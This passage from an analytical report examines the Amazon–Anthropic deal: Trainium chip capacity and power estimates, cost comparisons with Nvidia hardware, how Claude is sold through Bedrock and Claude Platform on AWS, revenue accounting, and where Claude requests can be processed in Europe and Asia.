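| Trainium3 | The same, plus cooling | 1.44 | 0.69 million | 3.5 million |

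Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said whether the 5 gigawatts include cooling. They might, because the published figure for New Carlisle appears to include it. DataCenterNews reports 2.2 gigawatts for the finished site, while Epoch AI expects 1.9 gigawatts for computing equipment alone, and cooling would account for most of the difference.

On these estimates, a gigawatt of Trainium3 has only about a third more peak 8-bit compute than a gigawatt of Trainium2. But Amazon claims that Trainium3 UltraServers are four times as energy-efficient. Amazon may be measuring the work the chips do in practice, which also depends on memory, links and software. Trainium3 chips may also draw less than 1.2 kilowatts each, in which case a gigawatt would power more of them.

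The real mix will include Trainium4 and perhaps later chips. AWS says Trainium4 has ten times the 4-bit compute of Trainium3 and is twice as power-efficient. If both claims refer to the same calculation, each chip will draw about five times as much power, so a gigawatt will power far fewer chips, but together they will do twice as much computing.

### What had arrived by December 2026

In April, Anthropic expected the first new Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter and Trainium3 later in the year, totaling nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of December. Epoch AI's satellite images and estimates are the best public evidence of progress.

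| Date | Power for computing at New Carlisle (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 398 |
| December 2025 | 626 |
| March 2026 | 910 |
| October 2026 | 1,037 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 1,925 |

Chen and Patel reported in October that Anthropic was using Trainium3 to serve customers, though they did not say how many of the chips Anthropic had. Epoch AI's figures for the two buildings that opened most recently at New Carlisle also fit Trainium3 better than Trainium2.

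The nearly 1 gigawatt of new capacity that Anthropic expected is harder to confirm. New Carlisle gained only about 127 megawatts between late March and October. If Anthropic was counting from January, the gain was 411 megawatts, less than half of what it expected. Most of the new capacity would have to be at other sites or arrive in the last weeks of the year.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI often infers that a building is running from how long ago its roof was finished, and it says about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if the 127-megawatt estimate were off by that much, the true figure would still be far below a gigawatt.

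Amazon was installing chips fast enough to make the target plausible. Jassy's figure of one AI chip about every 14 seconds, also reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), comes to about 2.25 million a year. AWS plans to install 2 million Nvidia chips over the next two years. If Amazon kept up the October pace, that would leave about 1.25 million other chips a year, presumably mostly Trainium. A gigawatt of Trainium3, not counting power for cooling, would take eight months of that supply.

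Amazon and Anthropic signed the deal a little over eight months before the end of the year. To deliver nearly 1 gigawatt by then, Amazon would have had to give Anthropic most of its new Trainium chips, although other customers wanted them too.

Neither company has published a completion date for the full 5 gigawatts, and because the agreement is for "up to" 5, Anthropic may never use that much. If Amazon had 1 gigawatt in place at the end of 2026 and added another every eight months, it would reach 5 gigawatts around August 2029. At 1 gigawatt a year, it would take until the end of 2030. The spending commitment runs until April 2036, so a much slower schedule would also fit the contract.

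It isn't clear whether the million chips already in use count toward the total of up to 5 gigawatts. Anthropic called it "new capacity", which suggests that they do not, but Amazon's announcement left out the word "new".

### Electricity, memory and construction

Five gigawatts is a very large amount for one customer. New Carlisle, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, had about a fifth of that. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have less than half of the five gigawatts.

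Amazon therefore needs several large sites with good connections to the grid, and few places offer that much power quickly. It chose New Carlisle partly for the site's access to transmission lines, according to TelcoNews. The local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, worked with Amazon on the high-voltage equipment.

Opening dates are fairly predictable because construction takes so long. Epoch AI saw foundations for the next buildings at New Carlisle in May 2026. Earlier buildings took 22 months to go from that stage to operation, so it expects the new ones to start operating in March 2028. At that pace, a site that reached the same stage in December 2026 would open around October 2028.

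New Carlisle cools its equipment with outside air, which suits the 64-chip version of Trainium3 but not the 144-chip one. Amazon can keep filling air-cooled buildings with the smaller version, so a shortage of liquid-cooled space need not delay Trainium3.

Memory is another possible bottleneck. Only a few companies make high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia and other chip designers need it too. Patel and colleagues (2025) report that Amazon switched from Samsung to SK Hynix and Micron to get faster memory for Trainium3. A full 5 gigawatts of Trainium3 would need about 600 million gigabytes of memory. Amazon listed memory chip supply among the risks to its plans when it announced the deal.

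The cost could also slow the work. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion, including chips, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, not far below the $220 billion that Amazon plans to invest across its whole business in 2026.

Amazon also has other customers to supply. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported in October that AWS had more demand than it could meet, with capacity booked for the rest of the year and most of 2027. If a building opens late, Amazon may have little spare capacity to offer Anthropic instead.

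### Whether Trainium is cheaper

Jassy said in April that Amazon's chips offered "high performance at significantly lower cost". Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) claimed that Trainium2 had 30–40% better price performance than the Nvidia-based servers AWS then rented out. Amazon later said that customers including Anthropic had cut training costs by up to 50%. According to 鲍, Amazon said in October 2026 that its Trainium and Graviton chips had saved customers more than $2 billion in one quarter. The size of such savings depends on what Amazon assumes customers would otherwise have bought.

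SemiAnalysis provided the best outside test in November. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 did more inference per dollar than every other AI chip in the comparison except Vera Rubin, with an advantage of up to 2.28 times over the GB300.

Almost all of that advantage came from the lower cost of the hardware. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives a cost of $1.05 an hour for a Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for a GB300 chip, a ratio of 2.2. The rest came from Trainium3's 4% lead in performance.

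The test resembles a large part of Anthropic's business because it replays 393 real Claude Code sessions. The typical request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). But the test used GLM, an open model, and Claude may perform differently on the same chips. The test also measured only inference, so it does not support Amazon's claim about the cost of training.

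Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results itself, and Chen and colleagues thank its engineers for helping to validate their experiments. The benchmark code is public, so others can check the method, but a repeat of the test without Amazon's help would be stronger evidence.

Trainium3 was slower to start answering. At the 90th percentile, users waited 4.5 seconds for the first word fragment, compared with 1.8 seconds on the GB300. This delay matters little for an agent that works for an hour, but people notice it in a chat. Amazon's new Trainium3SR system adds a second chip to speed up the answer once it has begun (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Trainium3 still reads the prompt, so the new chip may not shorten the initial wait much.

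The $1.05 is an estimate of what it costs to own and run the chip, before Amazon's profit, so Anthropic's price could be higher. At that rate, a gigawatt of Trainium3 would cost $6 billion to $8 billion a year, less than the $10 billion to $15 billion that Amodei gave as a typical price. The two companies have not published the contract prices that determine how they share the difference.

The evidence therefore supports Amazon's claim for inference against the GB300, which many of its competitors were running in 2026, but not against Vera Rubin, which AWS now rents out.

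### Leaving Nvidia's software

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, usually through a toolkit called PyTorch. Until recently, moving a PyTorch program to Trainium meant adding special instructions throughout the code and giving up some standard features. AWS has since built a version of PyTorch for Trainium that, in theory, can run many programs after a one-word change. Chen and Patel tried it for a couple of weeks and liked it, but ran into bugs and called it "nowhere close to the maturity" of CUDA.

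Anthropic took a more laborious approach, writing its own inference software and low-level kernels for Trainium. Jonathan Gray, an Anthropic engineer, demonstrated this kind of tuning at Amazon's annual conference, in a talk transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

Writing kernels by hand can be worth the expense at Anthropic's scale. According to AWS figures that Patel and colleagues reported in 2025, handwritten kernels reached about 60% of Trainium3's peak speed when training a conventional model, while automatically translated programs reached 43%. The handwritten kernels therefore got about 40% more work from the same chips and electricity. That would save a company with a million chips enough to pay the engineers, though it might not with only a few hundred.

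Trainium also has one software advantage, a performance analysis tool that shows engineers in detail what each part of the chip is doing and where it is waiting. Anthropic's head of performance has said publicly that this kind of analysis is much better on Trainium than on Nvidia's chips.

Kernels written for Trainium do not run on Nvidia or Google chips. Anthropic uses all three, so it has to tune Claude separately for each and update every version as its models change. This work gives it a choice of suppliers but also makes each one harder to leave.

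### Anthropic's part in designing the chips

Anthropic also influences the design of the hardware. According to Amazon, Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily with those at Annapurna Labs, about everything from small optimizations to the architecture of the next generation of chips. Annapurna uses what it learns from Claude's training to decide what to change.

Several choices in Trainium2 and Trainium3 fit Anthropic's needs. Patel and colleagues (2025) write that most Trainium2 chips went into the 64-chip UltraServer because Anthropic preferred it for running its models. Trainium3 does 8-bit calculations twice as fast as Trainium2 but 16-bit calculations at the same speed. Most developers train in 16 bits, but Anthropic has the expertise to train in 8 bits, so the unchanged 16-bit speed matters little to it.

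Anthropic's priorities also influenced the software. At launch, programmers had to manage Trainium3's cores individually or in pairs, which gives experts more control but makes small experiments harder. Many researchers would rather treat the whole chip as one device. AWS delayed that option until 2026, partly because it was not a priority for Anthropic.

None of this proves that Anthropic asked for a particular circuit. Other large developers also use 8-bit training, and Amazon had its own reasons to favor cheap, efficient designs. Annapurna still leads the design, and the Taiwanese company Alchip does much of the physical layout of Trainium3. Anthropic seems more like a very demanding first customer than a co-owner of the chip.

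Other companies also benefit from Anthropic's advice. AWS already rents Trainium to them, and Jassy has said Amazon will start selling the chips for use outside AWS in 2027 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Some of the buyers could be Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI has already committed to using Trainium through AWS.

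## How customers buy Claude through AWS

Anthropic said it would use some of the capacity in the April deal to serve AWS customers who use Claude in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service. Since May 2026, AWS customers have also been able to buy Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's own developer platform, which they access and pay for with an AWS account. In April, before this second option was available, Amazon counted more than 100,000 customers running Claude on AWS.

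### One request on each route

Suppose an insurance company uses Claude on Bedrock to summarize a contract. The company's software signs the request with its AWS credentials and sends it to a Bedrock address. AWS checks that the software has permission, runs Claude on systems that AWS operates, returns the summary, and adds the charge to the company's AWS bill. Anthropic does not normally receive the contract.

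With Claude Platform on AWS, the company also sends its request to an AWS address and can use the same credentials. AWS checks the permission, creates a digital pass that identifies the company, and forwards the request to Anthropic, which runs the model. Anthropic measures the company's usage every hour and reports it to AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for other companies' software. AWS puts the total on the company's monthly bill.

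The table compares the two routes, using Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* as it stood in July 2026 and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* as of November 4.

| | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | AWS | Anthropic |
| Who handles prompts and answers | AWS, which does not share them with Anthropic | Anthropic, outside AWS's security boundary |
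| How the customer signs in | AWS credentials | AWS credentials, or a key created in the AWS console |
| Which contract applies | The customer's AWS terms | AWS's terms, plus Anthropic's commercial terms, data processing terms and usage policy |
| Who sends the bill | AWS, for its own service | AWS, for a Marketplace purchase from Anthropic |
| When new features arrive | On AWS's schedule; no Agent Skills or beta features | Usually the same day as on Anthropic's own platform |
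| Who sets usage limits | AWS | Anthropic |
| US health-record and high-security government rules | Supported | Health-record program not available; Anthropic directs both groups to Bedrock |

In April, Amazon promised that the platform would need "no additional credentials, contracts or billing relationships". This is true of billing and mostly true of credentials, but customers have to accept Anthropic's terms when they sign up. They also have to create a separate Anthropic account, even if they already have one.

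The two companies describe their responsibility for data on the platform differently. Anthropic calls itself the processor of prompts and answers and says AWS handles billing and identity data. AWS calls both companies "independent data processors" in its documentation. The descriptions are compatible if AWS means that it processes only the billing and identity data, but a customer with strict privacy duties would want that in writing.

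The difference in timing between the two routes mainly affects features. Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, reached both routes on September 1, according to Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). But if AWS had not changed its offering since July, Bedrock customers that month could not use Agent Skills, which let Claude produce spreadsheets and slides.

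The routes also use separate pools of computing capacity, and neither shares its pool with customers who buy directly from Anthropic. A company can therefore send requests through one route when the other is overloaded, which would have been useful during the spring shortage.

### When the platform opened

Amazon's summary of the deal on April 20 listed the Claude Platform as "available on AWS", but the platform was not yet open to everyone. The next day Anthropic corrected its own announcement to say the platform was "coming soon" and told customers to ask their account teams for access.

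The platform became generally available to AWS customers on May 11, in 17 regions from Oregon to Jakarta. AWS (2026) recommended it for development teams and enterprises that did not need to keep their data in a particular region. At launch it offered Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. By July it offered nine models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, and covered all of AWS's commercial regions. Fable 5.1 followed in September.

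In July, customers still could not set a spending cap inside the platform or use "fast mode", and an agent working on its own had to stop for a new sign-in after six hours. New customers started on the lowest usage tier and had to ask Anthropic for a higher one.

### The dispute over Bedrock's data

Many companies choose Bedrock mainly because their data stays with AWS, but this was briefly untrue for Anthropic's best models. When Fable 5 arrived in June, Bedrock customers could use it only if they let AWS send their prompts and Claude's answers to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep them for 30 days, and its staff could review them, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported.

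Anthropic made this rule to catch new kinds of attack that its automatic filters had missed. It applied the rule on every cloud that offered the model. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that the rule defeated the purpose of Bedrock and left customers with "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". A German user called it a deal breaker. Hospitals and other health companies also had a legal problem, because their privacy agreements with AWS did not cover Anthropic.

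The rule had been in force for three days when Anthropic, citing a US export control directive, asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 from all users. The model later returned, and by September the companies had a different arrangement. AWS now keeps Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically. AWS staff may read what the system flags, but nothing goes to Anthropic. Older Claude models on Bedrock are unaffected.

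AWS and Anthropic have also built a program, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that is meant to let eligible customers keep this data in a cloud environment they control, according to AWS (2026). Until December 31, 2026, AWS stores none of these customers' Fable traffic. After that, the 30-day rule will apply to them too, but AWS plans to let them hold the data in their own storage, under their own encryption keys.

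The episode shows that Anthropic can set conditions even on Bedrock, which AWS runs. It also suggests that Bedrock's privacy promise mattered enough to AWS for it to work out a replacement within three months.

### How much Anthropic sells through the clouds

Cloud companies bill these customers, collect the money and pass it on to Anthropic after taking a fee. EconoTimes reports what share of Anthropic's revenue came this way, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's total revenue through June 2026. The dollar amounts in the last column are calculated from these two sources.

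| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Sales through cloud marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | About $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | About 44% | About $14.6 billion |

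"Marketplace" must cover more than AWS Marketplace and its equivalents. Claude Platform on AWS did not exist in 2025, so most of that year's sales presumably came through Bedrock and Google's similar service. AWS Marketplace also sells Claude for Enterprise, a separate product, under fixed-term contracts.

The cloud share of sales works out at about 40% for the third quarter of 2026 alone, down from 48% in the first half, so direct sales were growing faster than cloud sales even though AWS customers had a new way to buy Claude.

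Anthropic has not published Amazon's share of these sales. The closest figure covers Amazon and Google together. It comes from a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, which 龙 relayed in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Reuters calculated that in 2025 Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion, or about 16%. Amazon's rate could be higher or lower, and it could differ between Bedrock and the newer platform.

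At the same rate, cloud providers would have earned about $2.4 billion from Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026. Even if Amazon had collected all of that, it would have been making $3.2 billion a year from selling Claude, far less than the average of $11 billion a year that Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS computing power.

### Where a customer's $100 goes

The example below shows how $100 of Claude usage is divided under each route. Only the fee and the computing cost are based on reported figures, and both are averages from other parts of Anthropic's business.

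| | Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays AWS | $100 | $100 | The price is the same on both routes, with no discount or tax |
| AWS keeps a fee | $16 | $16 | The 2025 average for Amazon and Google applies to both routes |
| Anthropic receives | $84 | $84 | None |
| Anthropic pays for the chips that answer the requests | $15, to AWS | $15, to AWS or another supplier | Anthropic pays on both routes, at its average cost for the first half of 2026 |
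| Anthropic has left for research, staff and other costs | $69 | $69 | None |
| AWS receives in total | $31 | $16 to $31 | None |

The computing cost comes from Kahn's estimate for serving customers in the first half, which was about 15% of revenue.

The least certain assumption is that Anthropic pays for the chips behind Bedrock, which AWS operates. Neither company has said so directly, but Anthropic has said it will use some of its new capacity for Bedrock, which suggests that it does. The size of the fee also suggests this, because AWS would have almost nothing left of its $16 if it had to pay for the chips.

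The fee on Claude Platform on AWS is also a guess. AWS may charge less there because it only checks the customer's identity, forwards the request and sends the bill. At 5%, AWS would keep $5 of each $100 in sales, and Anthropic would have $80 left after paying for the chips.

Usage on the platform is billed in "Claude Consumption Units" at a fixed price of one cent each, so $100 of usage appears as 10,000 units. Anthropic applies any agreed discount before converting the charge to units, so a 10% discount would reduce that bill to 9,000 units, or $90, according to AWS. Customers who require processing within the United States pay 10% more on the platform, and CloudZero reports the same premium for tying Bedrock requests to one region.

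### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic uses gross reporting, so it counts the customer's full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's $16 fee as a sales and marketing cost. Under net reporting, it would record $84 of revenue and no fee. Its profit would be the same, but its revenue would be lower and its profit margin higher.

The choice depends on which company is the "principal", the company that controls the service before the customer gets it. A company that only arranges the sale is an "agent" and records just its commission. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), said two companies with the same business model could reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it is responsible for pricing and delivering the service.

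Anthropic's case for being the principal is easy to accept for Claude Platform on AWS, where it runs the model, sets the prices and has its own contract with the customer. The case is harder to accept for Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, handles the data, sets the usage limits and bills the customer as if Claude were its own product. Anthropic still has arguments there, since it makes the model and says it sets the price. But someone who knew only what a Bedrock customer sees could reasonably conclude that AWS is the principal.

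OpenAI's Denise Dresser argued in her April memo that Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google inflated its run rate, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. By June, OpenAI was telling investors and employees that the arrangements inflated it by billions of dollars.

OpenAI was roughly right about the dollar amount. If 48% of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate in May came through clouds that kept 16%, net reporting would have lowered the run rate by about $3.6 billion. But that is less than 8% of the total, within the 6–10% range that a source familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios. Net reporting would have lowered revenue for the first nine months of 2026 from $33.2 billion to about $30.9 billion.

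A fair comparison of the two companies' revenue would put both on the same basis, and moving OpenAI to gross reporting would change the gap more than moving Anthropic to net. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* that when a customer spends $1 on OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI records only its own cut of 20 cents. Albergotti's source estimated in April that gross reporting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue.

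### Why Amazon sells a rival to Bedrock

Claude Platform on AWS competes with Bedrock for some customers and gives Anthropic a direct relationship with them. In a launch post that HKU SPACE republished as *Introducing Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS says the platform "complements" Bedrock. That is plausible for banks, hospitals and government agencies, which may have to stay on Bedrock, but less so for software companies that want the newest features and have no such requirement.

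But that company could already leave Bedrock by buying directly from Anthropic. Amazon would then lose the whole fee, and the customer's Claude spending would move off its AWS bill. If the customer moves to the new platform instead, Amazon gives up some control over the product but keeps the account. AWS still collects a fee, controls who in the company may use Claude and keeps a record of the requests. It may also rent Anthropic the chips that process them.

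Large customers have a financial reason to buy Claude through AWS. Many promise AWS a minimum amount of spending in return for lower prices, and their usage of Claude Platform on AWS counts fully toward that minimum. Suppose a company has promised to spend $10 million this year but expects to use only $9 million of other AWS services. Buying $1 million of Claude directly from Anthropic would bring its total cost to $11 million, because it would still owe AWS the full $10 million. If it bought the same Claude usage through AWS, the total would be $10 million.

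Usage on Bedrock counts toward these minimums too, so the new platform removes one reason to stay on Bedrock. Amazon also gained a lead over its competitors, since AWS was the first cloud company to offer Anthropic's full platform. Amazon probably had little choice about the features, because Anthropic decides where its newest tools appear and was committing more than $100 billion to AWS in the same agreement.

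### What Anthropic gains and risks

Selling through AWS gives Anthropic customers it would otherwise have to win one at a time. Companies that already use AWS have approved it as a supplier, set up security controls and arranged billing. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that no single organization could easily match the reach of the cloud companies' sales networks. It pays about 16 cents on the dollar for that reach, and avoids some of the cost of finding and billing those customers itself.

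Claude Platform on AWS also lets Anthropic learn more about its customers. On Bedrock, AWS handles the account and the data. On the new platform, customers register with Anthropic, use its console and ask it for higher limits. Anthropic can see which features they use, and it negotiates their discounts.

Customers can also leave AWS more easily from the new platform. It uses the same request format and model names as Anthropic's own service, so a customer who later wants to buy directly needs to change little more than the web address and credentials. Moving from Bedrock to the new platform requires changing the web address, the model names and parts of the software, and customers on the oldest Bedrock interface must also rewrite their requests. Discounts do not carry over automatically in that move.

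AWS still controls the payments. At the end of 2025, customers reportedly owed Anthropic $909 million, with Amazon and Google responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either company could delay hundreds of millions of dollars in payments, even from customers with their own Anthropic contracts.

Amazon also competes with Anthropic. It has its own models, and Bedrock offers OpenAI's models alongside Claude, so an AWS salesperson can meet a customer's needs without selling Claude. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote its models. The new platform does little to limit what Amazon can see, because Anthropic's discounts still pass through Amazon's billing system.

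## Where Claude runs in Europe and Asia

For customers outside the United States, the choice between Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS also determines which countries their data can be sent to. As part of the April deal, Anthropic announced an "expansion of inference in Asia and Europe", which Amazon called "meaningful". Neither company named a site, a size or a date, or said how much of the 5 gigawatts would be outside the United States.

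### What has opened since April

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each a group of data centers in one area, such as Frankfurt or Mumbai. The best public evidence of the expansion is the list of regions where customers can run Claude on Bedrock.

On September 29, 2026, AWS began offering Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with all processing in Seoul, and Sonnet 5 with all processing in Singapore, as Blanco reported in *Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur* (2026). Bedrock can now also process requests to Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 on servers in India, according to Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India*.

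The table, based on AWS's technical guide *Claude Opus 5*, shows how narrowly a customer can limit where requests to Opus 5 are processed.

| Where the customer calls Bedrock | Smallest area in which Opus 5 requests can stay |
|---|---|
| Sweden or Ireland | One region, in that country |
| Germany, France, Italy or Spain | Six regions, all in the European Union |
| Switzerland or Britain | The same six regions, plus the customer's own |
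| India | Two regions, both in India |
| Australia | Melbourne alone, or Melbourne and Sydney together |
| South Korea | Seoul |
| Japan, Singapore, Taiwan, Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand | No limit; requests can go anywhere in the world |

Customers in Japan had a better choice with older models. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* lists a Japanese option for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

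These lists show where Claude is available but not how many chips each location has. They are also weak evidence that Amazon has delivered the European part of the deal, because Bedrock already offered European routing for models released in 2025. Some of the new capacity may serve customers who buy directly from Anthropic, which does not publish a list of regions for its own service.

Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a London company, $45 billion over six years for capacity at a data center in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026).

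### Why location matters

Distance adds little delay, because a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in about a tenth of a second, while a large model can take several seconds to begin its answer.

Capacity at busy hours is a better reason to care about location. Bedrock may restrict requests at peak times, and spreading them over several regions eases the problem, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Worldwide routing should help most because busy hours differ between time zones. When it is 10 a.m. in Frankfurt, offices in Paris and Milan are just as busy, but it is 4 a.m. in Virginia, where chips are more likely to be free. A customer that keeps its requests in Europe therefore depends on how much capacity AWS has built there.

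For banks, hospitals and government agencies, the main reason to run Claude in a particular region is often a law or contract that requires data to stay there. These rules can cover where a company stores data, where chips process it, or which governments can order the operator to hand it over. Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the others. For example, chips in Ohio can process a request from Frankfurt without keeping a copy, and an American company that stores a file in Frankfurt can still receive a US court order for it.

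Bedrock does not retain Opus 5 prompts or answers by default, according to AWS (2026). *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe* (2026) says that if a customer turns on logging, the logs stay in the region the customer called. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns that, to detect abuse, AWS may store prompts and answers in other regions on a request's route, even ones the customer never enabled. The Opus 5 default should prevent this, but customers need to check the rules for any other model they use.

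### How Bedrock routes a request

A company's software sends a request to Bedrock in one region, such as Frankfurt. The model name in the request determines where AWS may process it. For Opus 5, a name that starts with "eu" lets AWS choose among six regions: Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland and Paris. A name that starts with "global" lets AWS use any of its commercial regions. Customers who call Stockholm or Ireland can also keep the request in that region.

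The EU list is fixed. To include a new region, AWS has to create a new list with a new name, so a setup that a bank's lawyers have approved does not change without the bank's knowledge. The worldwide list grows as AWS adds regions.

Programmers can easily choose the wrong list by accident, because AWS uses the global name in all of its sample code for Opus 5. Copying that name into a hospital's software could send patient records to another continent.

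Customers can keep Opus 5 requests in a single European region only through the newer of Bedrock's two interfaces, but AWS recommends the older one for new applications.

The table compares the documented choices on Bedrock and on Claude Platform on AWS. The choices for Claude Platform come from Anthropic's *Data residency*, and the entry for Fable 5.1 comes from AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Where a request can run | Bedrock, called from the EU | Claude Platform on AWS |
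|---|---|---|
| One region | Opus 5, in Stockholm or Ireland | Not offered |
| EU regions only | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Not offered |
| United States only | Not offered | Claude 4.6 and later models, for 10% more |
| Worldwide | All of the models above, plus Fable 5.1 | All models |

Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. AWS sets regional coverage separately for each model, so a new version may not have the same regional options as the one it replaces.

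Claude Platform on AWS has a separate setting for where Anthropic stores data, and the only option is the United States. Customers can ask Anthropic not to retain their prompts, but this does not change where Anthropic processes them.

In *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, Anthropic says European customers can select "country-specific deployment options" through its cloud partners. Bedrock offers this option for Opus 5 in Sweden and Ireland but not in Germany, where AWS can send a request to any of the six EU regions.

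### A German hospital or bank

If a German hospital wants Claude to summarize patient records and its contracts require all processing to stay in the EU, the simplest solution is to call Bedrock from Frankfurt using the EU name for Opus 5.

The hospital should also set its AWS permissions to reject the global name, so that employees cannot use it by mistake. But it has to allow all six EU regions, because requests fail if its account rules block even one. A rule that permits only Frankfurt would make the EU option unusable. Programming tools need the same care, because the standard routing lists for Claude Code cover several regions, according to HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a republished AWS guide.

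| Setting | Does processing stay in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Bedrock in Frankfurt with EU routing | Yes, but not necessarily in Germany |
| Bedrock in Stockholm or Ireland, with one region | Yes, but outside Germany |
| Bedrock in Zurich or London with "EU" routing | Not guaranteed; AWS may process the request in Switzerland or Britain |
| Bedrock with worldwide routing | Not guaranteed |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Not guaranteed with worldwide routing; no with the US setting |
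| Claude in the hospital's own data center | Yes, in Germany |

The last option, AWS AI Factories, became available on December 2, 2026. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) says that AWS installs and runs the equipment, while the customer provides the space and power. Only that customer, or a group it chooses, can use the chips. This would suit a bank whose data must stay in Germany, but a single hospital would probably have too little work to justify the equipment unless it shared the cost with others. Amazon named the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the organizations interested in using Claude this way.

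The hospital cannot use Fable 5.1 with EU routing. The Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program that AWS built with Anthropic would not help, because it changes where the data is stored, not where the model runs. Fable 5 was available in Stockholm when it launched in June, but customers had to let their data leave AWS. Fable 5.1 removed that requirement in September, but by then customers in Europe had only worldwide routing.

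The loss may be small for most work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. If AWS offers EU routing for Opus 5.5, the hospital would mainly miss Fable on its hardest problems. It would still lack some features that Anthropic offers only on its own platform.

EU routing costs the same as using one region, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*. Worldwide routing is about 10% cheaper, as chaosreload notes in *Amazon Bedrock Cross-Region Inference Profile 实测* (2026). A hospital that would spend $1 million a year with worldwide routing would pay about $1.1 million to stay in the EU. It would also have fewer regions to fall back on when European demand is high.

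### Whether US law can still reach the data

AWS and Anthropic are American companies, so the CLOUD Act of 2018 applies to them even if every request stays in the EU. Under the act, US authorities with a valid warrant can make a company under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* reports that many buyers doubt whether a provider based outside Europe can be credibly independent of foreign governments.

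Part of Amazon's answer is that it has little data to hand over. AWS promises in *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that neither its own operators nor Anthropic's can see prompts and answers. If AWS also keeps no copy, it would have no prompts in Bedrock to hand over under a later court order. This is a good answer for Opus 5 but a weaker one for Fable 5.1, since AWS may keep that model's traffic for up to 30 days. It also does not protect the patient records if the hospital stores them elsewhere in AWS in a form that AWS can read.

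Amazon also offers the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from AWS's other regions, and only EU residents or citizens located in the EU operate it, through European legal entities, according to *Opening the AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026). Technical controls are meant to block access from outside the EU. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* reports that the investment is €7.8 billion and that the cloud can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Amazon plans to extend it to Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal.

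These measures would make it harder for Amazon's American staff to obtain a customer's data. But Amazon still owns the European entities, so a US court could try to make it obtain the data through them. A customer that wants to rule this out would need an operator with no American owner.

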